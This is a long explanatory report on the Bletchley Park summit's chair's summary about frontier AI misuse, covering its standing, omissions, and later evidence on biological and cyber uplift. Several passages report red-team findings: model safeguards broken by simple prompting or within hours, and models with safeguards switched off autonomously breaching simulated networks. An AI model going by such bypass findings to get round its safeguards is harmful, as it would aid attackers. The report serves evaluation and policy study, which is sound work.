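# The Bletchley Park chair's summary on misuse of frontier AI (November 2023)

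## What was the misuse roundtable, and what standing does its summary have?

The UK government hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the dangers of advanced AI, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, a closed roundtable discussed how people might misuse the most capable AI systems, especially for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The UK published a nine-sentence summary of that discussion the same day on its web page *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which also contains the summaries of seven other roundtables. A chair's summary like this one is issued on the chair's authority, and the people who attended the meeting do not negotiate or sign it.

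People cite those nine sentences mainly because there is little other record of the discussion. Reporters could not enter the roundtables, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records that Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, later declined to tell MPs what individuals had said in closed sessions. The summary is also convenient to cite because it offers a flat statement about GPT-4 and weapons from an event that the United States, China and most of the leading AI companies attended. Ana Valdivia, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, relied on all eight summaries in comments published by the University of Oxford, writing that they "strongly highlight the necessity for AI regulation in the UK". Whether the summaries justify that reliance depends on who wrote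 them and who agreed to them.

*Frontier AI* is the UK's 2023 name for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The models it covers therefore change over time; in November 2023 they were GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, and its closest rivals. *Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm, as distinct from the system escaping human control. *Uplift* is the extra ability an attacker gains from AI compared with the tools they would otherwise have, such as web search. An *open-weight model* (usually called "open source" or "open access" in documents from 2023) is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and whose developer cannot withdraw it once released.

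### A summit about two risks

The UK government set out the summit's scope in an introductory note, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which focused on two risks. One was misuse, for example by a "bad actor" who gets help from AI with a biological or cyber attack, or with interference in critical systems. The other was loss of control over advanced systems. The note mentioned misuse by "non-state actors" in particular, so what governments and armies might do with the same models was not the main subject. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation largely to other international forums and to national policy.

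The timing was based on a forecast about 2024 models. Clifford told the MPs that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that the organisers expected models that year with 10 to 100 times that investment. Neither governments nor developers could predict what those models would be able to do, so the brief for the misuse session covered both "recent and next generation" models.

The organisers had planned for around 100 participants. About 150 representatives attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which covers the whole event. On day one they split into two sets of four roundtables. The first set covered risks: misuse, unpredictable jumps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society, including bias and election disruption. In the second set, participants discussed what developers,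 national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do in response.

Roundtable 1 covered misuse. It was meant to describe a danger, and most of the detailed discussion of remedies belonged to later sessions. The published programme, also part of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance, listed open-source models for the sessions on capability jumps and national policy but not for the misuse session, although a developer cannot revoke an attacker's access to an open-weight model.

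Day two was smaller and had two parallel tracks. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met "like-minded" governments and AI companies to discuss safety testing. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired a session for ministers from all the countries present, including China. Clifford told MPs that the split had been planned from the start and did not reflect a quarrel with China.

### Who sat in Roundtable 1

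There is no public list of the people in Roundtable 1. The official attendee list, another page of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance, includes about 120 governments and organisations but no individuals, and it does not show which sessions they attended. If the delegates divided evenly, each risk session had fewer than forty people, but nothing published confirms an even split.

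The chair was certainly François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's minister of innovation, science and industry. Hemmadi (2023) interviewed him on the summit's second day for *Champagne explores Canadian AI safety institute, touts country's role on 'transformative technology'*, an article in The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet. Champagne recalled that in "the session yesterday" he had been next to the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, and the chief executive of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation.

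He did not name the session. Before the summit, Hemmadi (2023), in *Canada looks to make mark at U.K. AI Safety Summit*, had reported that Champagne would chair the misuse roundtable and then join the one on national policymakers. The misuse session is the better fit. RAND was a partner of the UK government team that prepared the summit's research. It was also in the middle of a study comparing language models with ordinary web search as sources of help with biological weapons, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. And when Hemmadi asked about frontier risks, Champagne answered with what he had heard from experts about malicious actors and weapons. But the head of a security service could just as well have joined a discussion of national policy, so it is only probable that the two were at the misuse roundtable.

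The Government of Canada's press release *Canada helps shape global dialogue on the responsible and safe use* (2023) describes Champagne as leading a discussion on misuse "among governmental leaders". That phrase is probably just loose, since according to the UK's programme every roundtable would have "multi-disciplinary attendees", and the participants in this one included RAND, which is not a government. The release also reports, as the UK's summary does not, that Champagne highlighted Canada's new voluntary code of conduct for developers of generative AI.

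The only account of the mood is Clifford's description of the roundtables in general. He told reporters that opinions had varied and that the companies had faced some "tough questions". He told the MPs that big questions remained open across the summit on three themes: open-source models, how broadly to define safety, and the gap between countries that make AI and countries that only receive it. He did not link any of these themes to a particular roundtable.

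### The taskforce's demonstration

Delegates could draw on work by the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team inside the UK government that became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) around the time of the summit. Two days before the event, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), then 18 weeks old, announced ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress, which are also the subjects of the four risk roundtables.

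A week after the summit, Emran Mian, a senior official in the UK's technology department, told MPs that this early work had "animated" the discussions. He added that much of it had not been peer reviewed. Clifford said that each roundtable had opened with a presentation. When the MP Dawn Butler asked whether the committee could see the presentations, Mian said he would respond later.

The fullest public account came three months later. In it, the AI Safety Institute (2024) was frank that the demonstrations were not meant as "robust evaluations research"; they were meant to show a broad audience the state of the field. It summarised the demonstrations on societal impacts and on autonomous systems. For misuse it described research projects done before the summit, without saying which parts appeared on the day. So what the misuse room actually saw is an inference from that research, which had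 four strands:

- With the security firm Trail of Bits, the team broke a cyberattack into separate tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and extracting data, and had experts score how well language models did on each. The conclusion was that models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. The scores rested on expert judgement, with no comparison group of people working without a model.
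- Web search and language models often gave users broadly the same level of information. In some cases a model could also coach the user and troubleshoot, which might give uplift beyond search. But the models were frequently wrong, and so might even make a novice less capable.
- With the company Faculty AI, the team tested safeguards, the measures developers build in to stop harmful use. Basic prompting broke them immediately, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.
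- On a set of 101 microbiology questions, the accuracy of language models rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

The summary's opening point, that models like GPT-4 make attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated actors, closely resembles the first two of these results. An outsider cannot tell whether the delegates concluded this themselves or the summary is repeating what British researchers had told them at the start of the session. The taskforce's research and the roundtable's summary may therefore not be two separate pieces of evidence.

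### Whose words are they?

The page introduces its contents as points "discussed with the Chairs of each roundtable" and does not name a drafter. UK officials probably wrote the points up and went over them with each chair, but the phrase does not establish that Champagne approved the wording. The page also states that the UK is publishing the text "as Chair of the Summit, not as a UK government policy document", although the government's website files it under "Policy paper". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) page for the second day's roundtables carries the same disclaimer.

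Champagne chaired the roundtable, while the UK chaired the summit and issued the summary. It would be a mistake to quote the summary as Canada's position, and nearly as much of one to quote it as Britain's. According to the programme, each session would produce "conclusions". The published page contains "key discussion points, themes and emerging issues", which is a lower standard, and same-day publication left delegations little time to clear any wording with their governments.

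Three other documents from the summit are often confused with this one. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is the one that governments negotiated and endorsed; New Zealand joined them in October 2024. The overall Chair's Summary is the UK's account of both days. The UK government's testing statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), reports the outcome of Sunak's session with companies.

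| Document | Who stood behind it | What it bound anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse summary, 1 November | The UK as summit chair, after discussion with Champagne | Nothing |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | 28 countries and the EU | Nothing in law; a public resolve to cooperate on frontier AI risks |
| Chair's Summary, 2 November | The UK as summit chair | Nothing for participants; the UK promised to take the conclusions forward |
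| Safety testing statement, 2 November | The UK as chair, reporting on ten countries including itself, the EU and the AI companies present | Nothing in law; a shared plan to collaborate on testing |

Clifford told the MPs that the Declaration is "not a treaty" and creates no formal obligations. He said the parties to the testing agreement could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though the UK believed they had entered it in good faith. The misuse summary has less standing than either document, because no company and no government other than the UK's put its name to it.

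"Participants agreed" is therefore the wrong phrase for the misuse summary. The word "agreed" does not occur in it, and it consists of bare assertions and calls to action by an undefined "we". Stronger language came later, in the Chair's Summary of 2 November, which reported that participants across the summit recognised that harms from misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability were "particularly pressing". A week later the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a written statement from the technology department, repeated that line almost word for word. Both documents are the host's account of what participants thought.

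The UK, after talking to Champagne, reported these points as coming out of the discussion. This evidence does not show that China, OpenAI or any other delegation endorsed the claim about GPT-4, and the public record does not place them in the room. Governments did endorse a statement about misuse in the Declaration, whose signatories accept that "substantial risks may arise from potential intentional misuse" and single out cybersecurity and biotechnology. That sentence contains no estimate of what any existing model can do. Clifford told the MPs that the text had to stay "relatively high-level" to bring China and the United States into the same document.

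## What does the summary say about misuse, and what does it leave out?

The summary's nine sentences, grouped under five bullet points, mix two claims of fact, a forecast, two judgements about the danger and five calls for action. The difference matters to anyone who quotes the text, because evidence from 2023 can support or undermine a claim about GPT-4, while a call for "global and decisive action now" is useful only to the extent that it specifies who should do what.

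### What GPT-4 could do for an attacker

The first sentence of the UK government's text says that GPT-4 and equivalent models, which already existed, make it "slightly easier for less sophisticated bad actors" to carry out attacks. Its examples are cyberattacks and the design of biological or chemical weapons.

Whether frontier AI makes misuse easier depends on what it is compared with. A novice with GPT-4 is better off than a novice with no tools, but anyone who can open a chatbot can also search the web. The important question is therefore how much the models help beyond web search, and in the autumn of 2023 there was little evidence on it. The UK government had conceded this a week earlier in *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that it published on 25 October to inform the summit. *Frontier AI* says in its section on misuse that it was unclear whether frontier models added anything to existing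 tools such as web search, because "studies do not yet control for this".

The same section has other caveats that the summary lacks. Experts disagreed about how much AI would add to the biological risk. The effect of current systems on biological and chemical security was "still limited", and significant barriers remained for novel laboratory work. The uplift in cyber was also limited, because models often made things up or gave unhelpful answers. The word "slightly" conveys that the effect was small, but not that experts disagreed or that, for biology, AI might have added nothing over a search engine.

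"Designing" is also an odd verb for what GPT-4 could do. According to the discussion paper, general-purpose models had some ability to plan and troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Narrower systems trained on biological data, such as AlphaFold2 and RFdiffusion, could generate new proteins or help engineer a biological agent with a chosen combination of properties. Frontier models could make those tools easier to use. The summit's scope included narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, according to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), but the misuse summary does not mention them.

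The discussion paper and the summary are close in wording as well as in subject. The paper's misuse section opens with the same worry as the summary about help for "bad actors" and gives the same examples, plus disinformation. It also calls it almost certain that frontier AI will keep lowering the barriers for "less sophisticated threat actors". A footnote credits that forecast to a companion security assessment, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. Annex B also mentions the increasing "performance, availability and accessibility" of AI tools. The summary's corresponding forecast is that models will become more capable and accurate and "more prevalent and accessible to bad actors".

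This suggests a shared source, which would not be surprising, since the government produced both papers and its officials probably wrote up the roundtables. The summary of Roundtable 7, which had a different chair, contains nearly the same remark about being "only at early stages of understanding" AI systems. But these similarities don't prove copying. The word "slightly" is in neither of the October passages. The summary calls its forecast "very likely", a term that is not on the probability scale in Annex B, where the nearest entry is "highly likely" (80–90%). Delegates who had read the discussion paper could also have used the same phrases themselves. The government updated both papers in April 2025, so the comparison assumes that these sentences did not change.

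### A forecast and two judgements

The summary forecasts that models will very likely improve and spread, "so these risks will grow", which states the conclusion with more certainty than the premise. The conclusion also assumes that safeguards, defenders and physical obstacles will not keep up. For cyberattacks that was a fair assumption in the short run, because the government's discussion paper warns that AI-assisted defence might lag behind offence for a while. The assumption was shakier for weapons. Annex B forecasts that physical supply chains will remain an impediment to sophisticated physical attacks, since an attacker would still need components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge (know-how that people pick up only by doing the work), although it also says that these barriers are falling. The part of the forecast about capability came true quickly. The AI Security Institute's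 *Frontier AI Trends Report* records a rise from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to expert-level ones in 2025.

One of the two judgements is that "we" are at an early stage of understanding how the models work and what risks they pose, and therefore how to build adequate safeguards. This is the only statement of uncertainty in the summary.

The other judgement is that the risks to the public "are significant". Annex B contains a similar phrase, "The aggregate risk is significant", but that aggregate includes fraud, child sexual abuse images, political deepfakes and failures in infrastructure. The summary does not give the separate argument needed to show that slight help for unskilled attackers is a significant risk. One such argument is that even a small rise in the chance of a biological attack could matter a great deal, given how many people it might kill.

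A week later Clifford gave a rather different impression when he told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the risk of this kind of misuse from current models was "relatively low". He considered it an open question whether anyone could use the models for a large-scale cyberattack or to plan a biological attack from end to end.

The two statements are consistent if "significant" refers mainly to the models expected in 2024, on which Clifford based his own case for urgency. But the sentence in the summary is in the present tense and is about "these AI systems". Anyone who quotes it to show that the summit found GPT-4 seriously dangerous is claiming more than Clifford, the prime minister's own representative, was willing to claim.

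### Who is supposed to do what?

| Call in the summary | Who is to act | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Complement company safeguards with government action | Governments, none of them by name | No date |
| Work together, "especially on testing" | Governments, industry and experts | No date |
| Find ways to stop current and future models from enabling harm | "We" | "Urgent" |
| Acknowledge the risks and act on them globally | "We" | "Now" |
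| Work on the problem jointly | Frontier AI companies, governments, academic and civil society researchers | "Rapidly" |

None of the five comes with a way to measure progress. The closest to a standard is that models should not "enable bad actors to cause harm", but taken literally, no general-purpose tool could meet it, not even a search engine. A usable version would need a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. The summary doesn't include one, although the UK government's summary of the whole Bletchley event records a suggestion that models above certain thresholds should have to pass "gates" before deployment.

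The summaries of two other roundtables are more concrete than the misuse text, even though misuse was the risk that participants described as already present, if only slightly. Roundtable 5, which Michelle Donelan chaired, was about what developers should do. Its summary includes a demand for better company safety policies in "months, not years", along with standardised benchmarks from trusted outside bodies. That deadline is loose, but by the end of 2024 anyone could have checked whether it had been met. The summary of Roundtable 3, on loss of control, even raises a possible pause in some aspects of frontier development.

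The summary also gives no reasons for its call for government action. Clifford told the MPs that companies do not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them properly, and that they are under growing commercial pressure. OpenAI had no significant rival when it spent six months testing GPT-4, but he expected the pressure to release the next version early to be very large. A third reason, found in both the discussion paper and the taskforce's research, was that users could easily get past existing safeguards. The summary says only that companies had "started to put some safeguards" in place.

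Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) who attended the summit's first day, thinks vague urgency does harm. "Hype hurts security", he wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He recalled that governments had once warned, in good faith but wrongly, of a "Cyber 9/11". They put effort into a threat that proved close to non-existent and gave less attention to the flaws in ordinary software that let criminals and spies steal data on an industrial scale.

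Martin was mainly criticizing talk of human extinction, however, not the misuse session. He counted larger cyberattacks and easier access to biological weapons among the real problems ahead, called the government's pre-summit risk analysis credible, and thought the summit a success overall. The wording "slightly easier" is hardly hype, either. His warning applies better to the calls for action, which set no priorities for using limited money and staff. He preferred systems that are secure by design, with their makers and operators liable if they are not. The Roundtable 5 summary lists secure design among the foundational measures for AI developers, but the misuse summary includes no measures to protect the software and services that attackers would target.

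### Missing subjects

The summary has only nine sentences on misuse, so participants may have raised subjects that it leaves out. Some of these gaps still affect how useful the text is.

The most important omission is open-weight models, which the organisers had assigned to other sessions. The summary of Roundtable 2 makes the essential point that it is "impossible to withdraw an open access model with dangerous capabilities once released". It also raises a particular concern about misuse, then calls for open discussion of the benefits. Clifford told the MPs that supporters of open release argue that people should be able to see how powerful systems work and adapt them, and that a small number of American companies should not control them.

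The omission matters because the misuse summary's main remedy is safeguards around models. According to the discussion paper, fine-tuning an open model to remove its safety features was already fairly cheap, and a developer cannot monitor someone who runs a copy privately. In 2026 the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Safeguards on a leading closed model may therefore delay misuse by only a few months.

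The summary also leaves out state attackers. CSIS's Michael Frank noticed that the cyber discussion seemed to cover only non-state actors, while much of the worry in Washington was about China, including industrial espionage and the theft of AI companies' intellectual property. He suggested that the hosts had worked so hard to include China that they could hardly let the conversation become an argument between rivals. Biology was easier to discuss because every country at Bletchley had joined the treaty that bans biological weapons.

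Frank's explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. The government had chosen to focus on non-state actors before the summit, though it may have done so with the guest list in mind. Clifford gave a partly practical reason for leaving China out of the second day's testing talks, saying that Chinese AI companies do not serve customers outside China and Western ones do not serve customers inside it. Whatever the reason, the summary described only part of the threat. In January 2024 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* reported that state and non-state attackers, skilled and unskilled, were already using AI to varying degrees. The agency expected the more sophisticated uses to stay with attackers who had resources such as good training data, a description that fits states better than the summary's "less sophisticated" actors.

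The discussion paper's misuse section opens with disinformation, cyberattacks and weapons, but the chair's summary leaves disinformation out, and the word appears in none of the eight roundtable summaries. The taskforce had studied disinformation as part of its cyber work. The AI Safety Institute later reported that a language model had produced a highly convincing persona for a simulated social network, and that the researchers judged an operator could scale this up to thousands of personas with little effort. The omission was probably deliberate, since the organisers had left misinformation largely to other forums.

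The summary also doesn't discuss defence. AI can help to find and fix software vulnerabilities as well as exploit them, and both the discussion paper and the institute's account treat the balance between attack and defence as an open question. Leaving out defence makes any rise in what attackers can do look like a rise in risk, even though better defences could offset it.

The summary also doesn't mention DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check sequences and customers before they ship. All its specific remedies are about AI models. Screening works whichever model the attacker used, and it works at the physical stage, where Annex B's analysts thought would-be attackers still faced real obstacles. The discussion paper makes the related point that current AI is a particular concern where biological and chemical supply chains already have weaknesses.

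### Present harms

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Rishi Sunak an open letter objecting to the summit's whole agenda. Adam Cantwell-Corn of the campaign group Connected by Data announced the letter in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), which lists Amnesty International, Mozilla and the British and American trade union federations among the signatories. They called the summit a "closed door event" that concentrated on speculative dangers while people were already losing jobs to algorithmic decisions and facing unfair profiling for loans.

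Officials rejected the contrast between present and future risks. Emran Mian told the MPs that it was "massively oversold" and that civil society organisations had been at Bletchley. Clifford pointed out that one of the taskforce's presentations was about bias. The institute later published the figures from that research, which showed that a model recommended a career as a diplomat to a teenager who liked French and history 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less affluent.

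That answer is good on the agenda but weaker on who attended and what followed. CSIS reported that most of the civil society groups in London that week met separately at the British Library because they had not been invited. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, told Mian that the UK's voluntary scheme for disclosing public-sector algorithms had produced only six reports in over a year.

The letter came before the misuse summary, but a version of its complaint applies to the summary. Misuse was already causing harm in 2023. According to the discussion paper, criminals were using AI to impersonate trusted voices and write persuasive phishing messages. Annex B ranks digital threats, which include cyberattacks, fraud, scams and impersonation, as the most likely to materialise by 2025 and the highest in impact. Of these, the summary names only cyberattacks. Its other examples are biological and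 chemical weapons.

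## Have its claims about biological and cyber risk held up?

Later evidence can test two of the summary's claims: that GPT-4 and its rivals already made attacks "slightly easier" for unskilled attackers, and that the risks would grow. The second has held up better than the first, and the evidence for both is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

| Claim | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
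| Models in 2023 made attacks slightly easier | Unsupported for planning an attack; untested for laboratory work | Supported for reconnaissance and phishing, but only by expert judgement |
| The risks would grow | Supported for what models know and can write; untested for real attacks | Supported |

### How researchers measure uplift

The standard way to measure uplift, or how much an AI model improves people's success at a task, is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign people to do the same task with either the internet alone or the internet plus an AI model. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally skilled, so researchers can attribute any difference in success that is too large to be luck to the model.

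*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt a set of biology tasks without instruction. Of these, 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The staff assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks, which together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

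Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was therefore 0.79 times the other group's, but with only nine successes in total, this ratio is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

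The trial's finding of "no significant difference" is much weaker than a finding of "no effect". Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, but the tasks were far harder than they expected. At the completion rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

This makes it very hard to check the word "slightly", which the UK government never quantified. If it meant that AI helps a fifth more novices to finish, the share finishing would rise from 6.6% to 7.9%. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. No one is likely to run such a trial, so a slight effect on a hard laboratory task could be real and go undetected.

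The trial's other results suggest a modest benefit from AI. In cell culture, one of the three core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average, with more of its members than the internet group's reaching each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Even so, the upper end of the range makes a very large average effect from mid-2025 models unlikely.

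### What GPT-4 added in biology

Two teams published trials of 2023 models early in 2024, and neither found clear uplift.

Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND had about a dozen small teams role-play planning a biological attack over several weeks. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts scored the plans for viability, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. With so few teams, they could only have detected a large difference.

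OpenAI's trial, by Patwardhan and colleagues, was larger and used GPT-4. The 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, answered written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 among the experts and 0.25 among the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The experts used a version of GPT-4 without its usual refusals, which may be part of the reason they gained more. Even so, their larger gain fits poorly with the summary's claim, which was about less sophisticated attackers.

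A small positive effect that might be due to chance is roughly what one would expect if "slightly easier" were true, but it would often appear if the claim were false too. The claim is therefore unsupported for planning, but not refuted. It is untested for laboratory work because, as Hong and colleagues point out, both trials were exercises in planning or finding information. Their own trial offers some indirect evidence about laboratory work. If much better models in 2025 had at most a modest effect there, GPT-4 alone probably had less.

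### Biological risk since 2023

AI models have become much better at answering biology questions. The AI Security Institute has compared them with experts who have doctorates or equivalent experience, using more than 280 open-ended questions. The models did clearly worse than the experts in 2022 but overtook them at the start of 2024. By late 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts overall, and almost 90% higher on questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment.

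The institute also found that non-experts who used frontier models to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Success rates rise by a smaller factor than odds. If, for illustration, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the same ratio would put the AI group at about 54%. That would still be a large effect, far larger than any in the trials of 2023 models.

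Hong and colleagues' novices could still do poorly despite this, because writing a feasible plan and carrying it out are different skills. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up better from watching than from reading. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

A second reason is that a novice has to work out what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong, whereas in the tests specialists write the questions in technical language and the model only has to answer them. On one task the models often gave Hong and colleagues' participants incorrect DNA sequences and materials, so although the AI group placed its first orders sooner than the internet group, it was no more likely to order the right things. Many participants also did not use all of the models' abilities. The AI Security Institute found in mid-2025 that models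 could beat experts at diagnosing laboratory problems from images, yet 40% of the trial's AI group never uploaded an image.

The two bodies of evidence conflict on one point. The institute reports from its internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for the same correlation in cell culture and did not find it. Such a correlation is weak evidence, since determined people may both use the model more and do better for other reasons. Comparing randomly assigned groups gives better evidence, but the results for laboratory work remain inconclusive.

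Developers have had to make decisions without waiting for better trials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an expert panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. By September 2026 Anthropic had gone further, judging in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, that the model could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known chemical or biological weapon. That ability is the lower of the company's two capability thresholds for such weapons. The higher threshold is for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon, and Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of it.

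Three weeks later Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its next model, Claude Opus 5.5. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. In November 2026 Anthropic also placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below that threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

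"Meaningfully help" is a stronger phrase than "slightly easier", so in Anthropic's view the forecast of growing risk has come true for known weapons. But Anthropic is judging its own products, and the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial used models more than a year older, so the trial can't confirm or refute those judgements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes an updated threshold for novel weapons, which makes decisions before and after the change harder to compare.

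A dangerous ability adds less risk if safeguards keep attackers from using it. The AI Security Institute tested two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed ten minutes to get the first to answer requests related to biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. They had bypassed the safeguards on every system they tested, but a novice would probably need far longer. This protection does not extend to open-weight models.

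Actual misuse is the hardest part to observe. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The case involved scientists, so it is poor evidence about the unskilled attackers in the summary.

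### The UK's cyber forecast to 2025

Annex B, the UK government's security assessment from the week before the summit, gives a dated forecast for cyberattacks that can be checked. The table uses the wording of the April 2025 update.

| Forecast to 2025 | Stated likelihood | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates computer hacking | Unlikely (25–35%) | Did not happen in UK tests, though models came much closer in 2026 |
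| AI lowers the barriers for less sophisticated attackers | Almost certain (95–100%) | Probably right; tests show the ability, but not who used it |
| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | Did not happen; a gap of four to eight months remained |
| AI amplifies existing risks more than it creates new ones | "More likely", with no percentage | Right for cyberattacks, and still the official view in late 2026 |

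This is a good record, although four forecasts are too few to show that the percentages were well judged. The first row matters most, and the evidence for it comes from the AI Security Institute. In late 2023 the models it tested completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, which need less than a year of experience. By late 2025 the best models averaged 50%, and one had become the first to complete any expert-level task. But models still did badly at multi-stage attacks when the institute tested them in a cyber range, a network of computers built to imitate a target.

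AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies almost sixfold growth a year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

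These figures are less exact than they look. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure how far ahead they are. The institute also limits how much text a model can process per task, so the figures understate the model's ability.

Tests on simulated networks are closer to a real attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a small company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder successor, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models, both from OpenAI, broke into it in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing,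 according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Thesis9 also lists reasons for caution. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is strong evidence that models' cyber ability has grown since 2023, when they failed most beginner exercises, but weaker evidence about what a criminal could do to a well-defended company with the public version. The NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

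### Attacks outside the test range

Uplift depends on a person using the model, so tests of what a model can do alone do not measure it. For the systems of 2023, the closest official evidence on attackers is the NCSC assessment of January 2024. The agency judged that AI already gave attackers uplift in reconnaissance (research on a target) and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). That judgement is not based on a controlled comparison with web search. The lack of a comparison matters less for phishing than for biology, because a search engine does not write a persuasive message to a particular victim. "Slightly easier" fairly describes that kind of help and also fits the taskforce's pre-summit research.

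On 3 November 2026, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were finding and fixing record numbers of vulnerabilities, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them.

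Three weeks later the agency reported that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. Its specialists Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026), in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, warned about "agentic offensive frameworks". Security professionals originally built these programs, which let an AI model run an attack step by step, to test their own defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents, and that one such framework, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

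The agency found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited or in the tools that the AI agents used. It still called the result "an uplift in capability", because the frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. These findings are compatible, since an attacker who can try many more targets in the same time is more dangerous even with the same tools.

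The report is also relevant to the summary's forecast that attackers would find models easier to get. The NCSC blamed the rise largely on the frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Open-weight models have also been catching up. AISI measured their lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

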